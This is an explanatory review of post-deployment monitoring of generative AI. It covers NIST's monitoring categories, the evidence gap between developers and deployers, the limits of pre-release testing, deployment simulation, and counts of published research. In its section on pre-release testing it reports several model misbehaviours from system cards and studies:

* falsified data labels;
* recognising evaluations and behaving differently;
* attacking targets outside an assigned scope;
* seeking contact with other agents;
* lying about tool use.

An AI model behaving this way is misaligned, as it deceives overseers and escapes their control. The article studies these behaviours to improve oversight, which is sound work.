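# Post-deployment monitoring of generative AI as a research gap

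## What monitoring after release means

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated measurement of an AI system once an organisation has put it into use. It covers the system's behaviour, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, and, in the wider sense of the term, the effects of that behaviour on the people who rely on the system. Software engineers have long monitored their systems, but the practice is new for generative AI, which *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world conditions, defines as AI that can create new content such as text, images, videos and music. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that best practices, validated methods and a common terminology are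 still at an early stage.

People monitor a system, which includes more than the model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes a model as a function learned from data, and a system as the larger arrangement that makes the model useful: the data that feed it, the software and servers around it, the application that uses its outputs, and the people who run all this. Conventional software monitoring tracks response times, availability and error rates. Those still matter, but an AI system can stay online and return well-formed answers while they become less accurate, less relevant or less fair. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures because they trigger no software error.

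### One request, four layers

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model that it rents from an AI company. The AI company is the developer, which makes the model, and the shop is the deployer, which puts it to use. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken five weeks ago and asks whether she can still get a refund. Four kinds of safeguard apply to the answer she gets.

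Months before she wrote, the developer had carried out alignment training, which shapes a model to behave as its developer intends. The people who did it could see training examples and ratings of sample answers, but not this shop, its returns policy or its customers. They could change the model itself, and with it the behaviour of every product that uses the model. For example, *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's account of its own safety work, reports that staff worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation. They passed what they learned to the training team so that the Claude models would respond to conversations about self-harm with some nuance instead of refusing to engage.

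Red-teaming, a deliberate attempt by testers to make a system fail or cause harm, came next, mostly before release. Testers may have tried to talk the model into promising unreasonable refunds or revealing somebody's address. They saw only the behavior that their own attempts brought out. Red-teaming changes nothing by itself, but its findings give the developer a reason to retrain the model, build another safeguard or delay the launch. Before Anthropic launched its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, staff tested it and concluded that it could help people produce and spread spam. They then built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

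A guardrail is a filter or rule that checks a single request or answer while the customer waits. It has access to her message, the draft reply, and perhaps the earlier turns of the conversation, and it can block or alter the reply. Anthropic uses classifiers for this, which are versions of Claude that it has prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of policy violation. If a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to generate malware, the system can steer the answer by adding to the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany a conversation). In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether. The classifiers have to check trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, at tolerable cost and without getting in the way of harmless requests. A guardrail would probably let through a polite, fluent reply that gives the wrong refund deadline,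 since nothing about it resembles a violation.

Monitoring happens across many such conversations, usually after they end. Someone must first decide what the chatbot should do and how far it may stray. Naveed and colleagues describe the next two steps. The team collects metrics, logs, inputs and outputs, and where possible the ground truth (the correct answer or real outcome). It then examines this evidence using fixed rules, statistical tests, another model as a judge, or human readers.

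Suppose the chatbot handles 10,000 refund conversations a week. Staff check a random sample of 500 against the returns policy and find 15 that give a deadline the shop dropped in the spring. That is 3 per cent, or roughly 300 conversations a week. Suppose also that after a model update, the share of conversations the chatbot hands over to a human falls from 12 to 7 per cent. A guardrail with access to the returns policy could in principle have caught each wrong deadline, but not the fall in handovers, which is visible only across many conversations.

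Monitoring helps people decide whether to fix the underlying data, change a setting, return to an earlier version of the model, retrain it, or restrict what the chatbot may do. Like red-teaming, it does not fix problems by itself, and by the time it detects the wrong deadlines, some customers have already acted on them.

In practice the layers overlap. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time, but it also investigates patterns of violations and may warn or close an account as a result. It also monitors beyond single prompts and accounts. One tool groups conversations into broad topics while protecting privacy. Another summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which helps staff spot activity such as automated influence campaigns, whose individual interactions look harmless. Anthropic uses the results to update its guardrails. Most of this work targets misuse, however.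 The shop's outdated refund deadline breaks no usage policy, so a developer looking for abuse would have little reason to notice it.

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards, from training through to post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Skumanich and Kim (2026) make a similar case for monitoring in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*. They regard alignment training, red-teaming and guardrails as necessary, but argue that all three concentrate on individual prompts and responses, whereas some risks accumulate through repetition and reuse. They give the example of a writing assistant that several teams in one organisation use. Each text suits its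 purpose, and only someone looking across the teams would notice that unrelated documents have started to share the same narrative structure. The example is hypothetical and the paper is conceptual, so it shows that the earlier safeguards could miss such an effect, not that they often do.

### NIST's definition and its six categories

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system goes into at least partial working operation. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. A single field study would count under that definition. Elsewhere the report refers to repeated testing, which is needed to notice drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or performance.

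Rao and colleagues then sort monitoring into six categories and give a question for each. The right-hand column, which applies them to the shop's chatbot, is only an illustration.

| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | What the shop might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of refund answers that match the current returns policy |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages during a sale |
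| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers realise they are talking to a machine, and find the answers useful |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract other customers' addresses |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Answers that conflict with consumer law or the developer's usage policy |
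| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers consistently come off worse |

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation developed the categories from published papers and workshop discussions. Staff first drafted a taxonomy from 23 papers. They also gave the abstracts to three language models and asked each for a taxonomy, suggesting in the prompt that about six categories should be enough. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025. The report lists total participation as over 250, but its attendance figures for the separate events add up to 216 (33 federal experts, 26 outside experts, and 157 people at a meeting of the NIST AI Consortium). At the largest workshop, participants devised their own categories before seeing and criticising NIST's draft. The reading list meanwhile grew to 87 papers, each of which either described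 monitoring in a real application or advanced methods for measuring deployed systems. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments into categories and challenges.

This makes the report good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. It does not test whether any monitoring method works, and Rao and colleagues present documenting the challenges as their main contribution. The exact number of categories, six, is not very important because, as they acknowledge, the categories overlap. For example, a chatbot that leaks addresses after a faulty update could fall under functionality, security or compliance.

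The sixth category, large-scale impacts, fits awkwardly with the rest. To keep the work tractable, Rao and colleagues limit it to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and they exclude societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. The formal definition partly reconciles the category with these limits, because it covers measuring "system properties that have wide downstream impacts", so the system is still what is measured. The shop could track how often its chatbot discourages people from claiming refunds, and leave others to find out whether consumers in general are losing money.

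But unless someone measures downstream impacts, nobody can know which properties have them. The difficulties the report lists under this heading are also mostly about impacts. Workshop participants asked how to define impact, and one paper in the review discusses harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. An aggregate effect is a change in a group or society that no single conversation shows, and connecting it to a particular model is a separate problem from detecting it. NIST's scope rule keeps the definition manageable by excluding most of that work. Monitoring that covers the consequences of AI use, as well as the behaviour of AI systems, needs a wider definition.

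### Audits, incident reports and observability

One workshop participant asked NIST how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two as an open question. The clearest difference is independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for assessing leading AI companies, would have outside experts examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole and state how confident they are in their conclusions. Monitoring can be entirely internal, and it produces measurements more than verdicts. An auditor might check whether the shop samples its refund conversations and whether the 3 per cent figure is right. Frequency separates the two less clearly than it used to, because the same proposal includes continuous monitoring among its eight design principles, reasoning that a one-off document goes out of date.

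An incident report describes a particular event, and definitions of what counts as an incident can be narrow. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published practices for handling incidents with highly capable AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Three hundred wrong refund deadlines a week would hardly qualify. Even under a looser definition, a report of one misled customer shows that the error happened but not how common it is, because it doesn't count the conversations that went well. Incident reports can, however, reveal a failure nobody had thought to measure.

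"Observability" has two meanings. Engineers use it to mean how well a system's records let someone reconstruct what happened inside it. Naveed and colleagues cite studies of developers which argue that, for applications using language models, those records must connect the outcome with the prompts, the responses and the steps in between. The records come from telemetry, the data a running system records about its own use, and especially from traces, each of which links all the steps taken to answer one request. If the shop's chatbot looks up the returns policy and then gives a wrong answer, monitoring the answers alone would reveal the error, but a trace can also show whether the chatbot retrieved an old document or misread the current one.

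Skumanich and Kim use "observability" more broadly, to mean systematic visibility into how a system behaves and how people and institutions interact with it. They distinguish this from traditional monitoring and periodic audits. Their approach assumes no access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), training data or internal logs, and it avoids tracking individual users. An engineer and a policy researcher who both call for more observability may therefore want different data.

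### Who holds the evidence

The developer knows which version of the model was running and how it was trained, and can compare traffic across many customers when that traffic passes through its own servers. But it often has little idea what happens afterwards. According to an index of company transparency quoted by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how their model is being used unless a deployer monitors use, or receives and shares such information. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, there may be no central party that sees the traffic.

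The deployer has the context needed to interpret a model's answers. A shop, for example, knows its returns policy, has a record of who sent what back, and receives the complaints. But it has the conversations only if it chose to keep them. Anthropic's support pages advise customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, to turn on private storage for prompts and answers so that they can evaluate them. Deployers can also miss AI use by their own employees, who sometimes take work questions to AI services on personal accounts.

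Users know what they wanted from a model, whether they believed its reply, and whether they acted on it, but little of this information reaches anyone else. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy, in which case the responses don't represent the users who didn't answer.

Outside researchers have the least access but also the fewest commercial reasons to ignore problems. They can query a model from the outside, recruit volunteers, or ask companies for data. Some obstacles to getting company data are convenient for the company, but others are real. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest.

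To find out whether the wrong deadline cost customers money, someone would have to combine the developer's record of model versions with the shop's returns data and information about what the customers did next. Rao and colleagues list who is responsible for monitoring as one of the field's unsettled questions. It came up again at a later NIST workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, people there stressed that incident responders need visibility into deployed systems and clear responsibilities across vendors.

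## Why tests before release do not replace monitoring

Monitoring takes time and money, and it depends on evidence that several organisations hold and seldom share. However, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers cannot learn all they need from pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model or system before release under mostly controlled conditions. The paper compares AI with medicine. Drug trials miss side effects in groups they barely covered, and doctors prescribe drugs for purposes nobody tested, so doctors, patients and manufacturers have to report problems afterwards. For example, reports to a US vaccine database helped to reveal myocarditis, a heart condition, in some people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. That led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

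The comparison is limited because a developer can run hundreds of thousands of test conversations without endangering patients. These tests could still miss at least five kinds of problem, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Rare failures

If testers run n independent conversations and none fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

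If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03 per cent, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number might be zero, but lowering the bound to one failure in a billion conversations would take three billion tests without a failure.

A small test can easily miss rare misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards released with the model, reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the task. It ran the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, which was enough to reveal the problem because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

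The rule of three assumes that test conversations are a random sample of those the model will have in use. Red-teamers instead pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so 10,000 clean results on hard prompts may be better evidence than the rule suggests. But if users ask for something that the test set doesn't contain, the rule gives no bound on the failure rate for those requests.

### Longer and stranger conversations

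Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. Developers have since improved on this. OpenAI, for example, now tests its models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with simulated users who respond to the model's answers, and it scores every reply instead of only the last. Testers can therefore produce long conversations, but they have more trouble knowing which ones people will actually have. OpenAI warns that its deliberately difficult simulations do not show error rates in average traffic.

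It is also unclear how much the length of a conversation matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast misbehaviour by having a new model write the next reply in real past conversations. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But many of the conversations already had several turns when the new model took over, so this result is weak evidence about effects that develop over months, such as a user's growing attachment to a chatbot.

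There is better evidence that conditions change after release. Williams and colleagues compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour over the weeks in which a single model was in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, though the largest changes were between models. OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during those weeks, so users did not necessarily cause the variation. Whatever the cause, a single measurement before release would have gone out of date.

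### One model, many products

A shop's chatbot and a medical assistant may run on the same model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, and S is the scaffolding around the model, such as the system prompt, memory, retrieved documents, tools and user interface. C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision.

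In a hypothetical example, two clinical products use models with identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the doctor its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before answering. Tests of the model alone cannot distinguish between these products, so a hospital cannot use them to determine which is safer.

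Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two studies of how much the scaffolding matters in practice. One is an audit of 16 well-known benchmarks (standard test sets), in which two outside coders scored how far each benchmark measures eight aspects of interaction. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial weight to the user's control over how the model works. Even WildBench, which was built from more than a million real chat logs, still scores a single response against a checklist.

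In the other study, Vishwarupe and colleagues put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to three models under four different system prompts. Coders who did not know which prompt was in use scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2. On the 12 questions that left out necessary details, a prompt asking for help with verification raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for such help from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under every prompt. Llama 4 Scout's highest average was 1.25, with the plain prompt, and it fell to 0.50 with the prompt that asked for verification help.

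This small experiment varied only the system prompt, based each average on 12 transcripts, and involved no real product or user. But OpenAI found a similar pattern when it tested models on office tasks such as email and sales. A policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, while Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. In simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

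These arguments support testing the whole product, which a deployer can do before launch. The shop could put a thousand refund questions to its own chatbot the week before it opens. The reason to monitor as well is that some parts of S and C change later, such as the returns policy, and nobody can reproduce others in advance, such as the customers. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies' existing tracking of product use is not enough, because clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether the deployer is getting what it wants, not whether users can check what the system tells them.

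### Models that recognise tests

A test poorly predicts a model's later behaviour if the model acts differently because it recognises the test. Researchers often look for signs of recognition in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from one training run in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, which drew on joint work with OpenAI from 2025. The share of samples with signs of test awareness rose from 2 per cent in the early version to 20.6 per cent in the late one.

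When Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. The talk's figures come from other models and probably other scenarios, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that with so much awareness, and only three days for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

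Models can recognise far more tests than they remark on. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked it to identify which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each conventional test set, and mistook only 5.38 per cent of real conversations for tests. The format often made a test recognisable, as when a prompt read like an exam question. Yet in one group of tests, which tempted models to cheat on tasks, the model's reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being evaluated in only 1.2 per cent of samples.

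*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic found hints of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.8 but judged that its effects on behaviour were modest. These effects are hard to assess because models do not always say when they suspect a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5. The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes reasoned correctly that the AI Security Institute's exercises were simulated, and the institute could not tell whether the model would have attacked real targets. Testers cannot correct for the bias because they know neither its size nor its direction. Monitoring largely avoids this problem because it examines answers that affect real customers, even if the model believes it is being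 tested.

### Effects across many uses

If 1,000 applicants for the same job asked the same assistant for a cover letter, each could get a good one, but the employer might stop reading them because they all followed the same plan. As with Skumanich and Kim's writing assistant, a test that scores one text at a time would not detect this problem.

Testers could catch part of this before release by generating 1,000 letters and measuring how similar they are. They could not find out how many applicants will use the assistant, how much they will edit the letters, or how employers will respond. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar distinction for misinformation. Testers can judge from a model's output whether a statement is true, but finding out whether people believe it requires studies with people, and finding out how it spreads requires research on the wider system.

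AI agents can also affect one another, and testing a single agent does not reveal what a large group would do once in contact. It can reveal whether an agent speculates about reaching others. OpenAI has begun to test whether agents working on separate tasks try to make contact, drawing on what it learned from the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at one set of security exercises, 43 per cent included speculation about other agents and the chance of reaching them, compared with under 4 per cent for Astra.

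Of the five reasons, this one has the least measured evidence to support it. Ordinary monitoring also helps least with this problem, because each developer sees only its own traffic.

### When monitoring comes too late

The obvious drawback of monitoring is that it finds problems only after they occur. Weidinger and colleagues want measurements that track real-world risks, but they also point out that risks found before release are cheaper to address and can be remedied more thoroughly. Drug companies test in stages for that reason, and aircraft makers start with simulations.

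A failure can do a lot of harm before reviewers discover it. Suppose, for illustration, that they read a random 1 per cent of conversations and always recognise a particular failure when they see it. On average, it will have happened 100 times by the time they find the first case, including that one. A rarer failure takes longer to find, but the average is still 100. If the failure is a wrong refund deadline, the shop can write to the customers and apologise, but even one instance of useful help with a biological weapon is too many.

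Reviewing everything shortens the delay but may not remove it. OpenAI has added automated monitoring to all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment. This monitoring uses significant computing power, and OpenAI still regards the model's own alignment as the main way to prevent harm.

The response to a problem found after release depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw an update, as OpenAI did in 2025 after one had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even physical products can be recalled, and Weidinger and colleagues note that active monitoring by US road safety regulators had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. A developer can't recall an open-weight model in the same way, because copies are on other people's computers and the developer may not know where. Reports of problems can still lead to warnings,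 changes to products built on the model, and a safer successor, but the old version stays in circulation.

These objections are sound, and they are reasons not to release a dangerous model in the hope of catching its failures later. But the tests still have gaps, and where damage is irreversible, those gaps are a reason to be cautious about releasing the model.

### Tests built from past conversations

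A more promising reply is to make the tests resemble real use. In December 2025, Williams and two OpenAI colleagues wrote about evaluations built from production conversations. A larger follow-up study in June 2026 used such evaluations to make forecasts that anyone with access to the production traffic could check. The method is called deployment simulation.

Williams and colleagues tested new models before release on recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and the new model wrote the next reply. An automated audit then looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, while a grading model counted the known kinds. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates with those from before release. They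 analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate of a kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts was right in 7. The median error of the simulation's forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or just under 7. The audit would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of from this period, if the team had run it in time. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which the researchers call calculator hacking.

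Individual forecasts were much more uneven. The table gives a selection from Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
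| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear. Calculator hacking instead tripled, so that prediction was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the problem.

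On average, the simulation did no better than a harder baseline, the assumption that rates would stay the same, although it came closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The team also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the results. The forecasts the team had registered before release were no better than the old rates either.

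Realistic tests may also be getting harder to build. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. In September 2026 OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, using another model to simulate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulations, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The comparison is imperfect because several models had produced that traffic. Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had said it suspected a test.

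Outside researchers can only run a weaker version of the method. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI suggests that people who volunteered their chats may have left out sensitive uses, and that habits have changed since then. Even OpenAI has no past conversations to replay for a new feature. The method also depends on monitoring before and after release, because the test questions come from recorded traffic and checking the forecast requires later traffic.

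### What each method can catch

OpenAI calls deployment simulation a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests, and people often describe monitoring as a complement to testing. How monitoring complements testing in practice depends on the kind of failure.

Testing before release is the only way to find a failure before any user encounters it. It works best for failures that testers can name and provoke, such as a model giving help with a weapon, and it then hardly matters how rare those failures are in everyday use. But testers cannot find failures they have not imagined, or failures that depend on customers and documents they have never seen.

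Monitoring can catch failures that recur in a particular product, including some that nobody had listed. OpenAI, for instance, uses AI judges to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse and to assess whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. But monitoring can also miss rare failures. In a sample of about 700,000 real replies, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three, which assumes that a single case is enough for detection, would have given a limit of about 1 in 230,000.

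Simulation before release can estimate how often familiar, fairly common misbehaviour will occur, but OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion real ones.

All of these methods also need a person or a grading model to recognise the failure in a transcript. For deception, Williams and colleagues often rely on the model's chain of thought to reveal its intent, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly. Testers could miss a failure that is rare, hard to imagine and irreversible, and monitoring would detect it only after the damage was done. To guard against such failures, developers have only cruder measures, such as limiting who can use a system and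 what it can do, or delaying its release.

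## How much published research studies models in use

The main attempt to count research on AI models in use is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit. The group examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with areas the group considers high-risk once a model is in use, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion.

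These percentages are easy to misread because Strauss and colleagues counted papers by topic, and researchers can study most of the topics without real users.

### How Strauss and colleagues counted

The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The team found most of the papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has nothing from Anthropic, so the team added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do the same for Meta, and they left out system cards.

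To find papers on safety and reliability, Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "risk", "bias", "testing" and "alignment", which about half of the papers contained. They then used a small OpenAI model to filter out papers that were not on the topic, which left 1,178. They also used a model to assign each paper to exactly one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. They do not report checking the labels against a human reader's.

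Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team divided each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of the citations. This reduces the sample to the equivalent of 3,578 university papers, including 438 on safety and reliability, and 1,527 company papers, including 255 on safety and reliability. The method is sensible, but it may give too little weight to studies of real use, which often need outside partners. If one Microsoft researcher tested a chatbot with nine doctors from a hospital outside the sample, their study would count as a tenth of a paper.

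The 4 and 6 per cent come from a separate keyword search of all the titles and abstracts, so they don't depend on the safety label or the eight categories. For example, "clinician" or "hospital" put a paper in the medical group, "phishing" or "disinformation" in the misinformation group, and "persuasion", "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter and agree) or "reward hacking" in the behaviour group.

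### What the search found

The table gives the number of papers in each area, weighted by authorship. The last column shows the share that also counted as safety and reliability research.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share on safety and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
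| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues give totals of 217 university papers and 67 company papers. The rows add up to three more than each total, presumably because a few papers matched more than one area.

Overall, the universities published a little over two papers for each company paper. The ratio was about six to one on medicine and misinformation, but the companies published nearly as many papers as the universities on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the database addressed moderation and filtering, and two of those were about how Google reviews advertisements.

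About one in six company papers was on safety and reliability, compared with one in eight at the universities, but the companies' safety research was increasingly about alignment and about testing and evaluation. Their choices also have a lot of influence on the field, since company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. The citation data are incomplete, however. They omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, whose 13,000 citations would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

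In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues estimate that around 15 to 35 per cent of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with issues after release. This estimate comes closest to measuring research on models in use. They had two models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7, classify the papers, counting only those that involved real-world telemetry, a user study or live monitoring. The range is wide because both models left many papers unclassified, and when pushed to classify them, Claude assigned most to the period before release. The share seems to have been about the same for companies and universities.

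### What the 4 per cent measures

Soon after publication, the same group, which calls itself the AI Disclosures Project, gave the figure a different meaning in a summary for general readers. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) says that 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. But the 4 per cent is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, including papers unrelated to safety. If all 67 company papers were about safety, they would be 26 per cent of the companies' 255 safety papers, but not all of them were.

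Across companies and universities, applying the percentages in the table's last column to the counts gives a rough estimate of 114 safety papers in the eight areas, or 16 per cent of all 693. The titles and abstracts of the other 84 per cent contain none of the keywords, but some of those papers may still study models after release.

The more serious problem is that a paper's topic doesn't show whether the model it studies is in use. The search would count a paper that measured hallucinations by putting a fixed list of questions to an unreleased model. It would miss a year-long study of 500 office workers using a chatbot unless the abstract mentioned one of the keywords. The search therefore includes papers it shouldn't and misses others it should find, and nobody has measured either error. In finance, only 18 per cent of the matching papers were about safety. Many of the others may just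 apply language models to financial text.

The eight categories have a similar weakness. One is called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so any paper assigned to it counts as research on the period before release, whatever data it used. Strauss and colleagues noticed that several papers on sycophancy and persuasion had been assigned to this or other categories, so they separated them out in the keyword search.

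The sample leaves out work by hospitals, banks, government institutes and firms that sell monitoring software unless they wrote it with someone at one of the eleven institutions, though all of them have reasons to study models in use. It would also have missed any paper whose title and abstract used only the terms "chatbots" or "AI assistants".

Even with these reservations, some of the counts are low. The search found the equivalent of only six company papers on sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness and reward hacking in just over five years, although the companies' products have hundreds of millions of users. The true number could be large only if the search missed most of the relevant work.

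### Other counts

In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Strauss and colleagues reused some of their data and regard their own findings as broadly confirming the same shift in emphasis. But because the earlier review was designed to map technical work on safe development, it can't show that research on the everyday effects of released products is scarce.

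Delaney and colleagues thought other areas might progress slowly without outside help: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. A forum post about the review, *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, warns that counting papers is crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that never becomes a paper. Researchers may learn more from one study of a million conversations than from 50 small ones.

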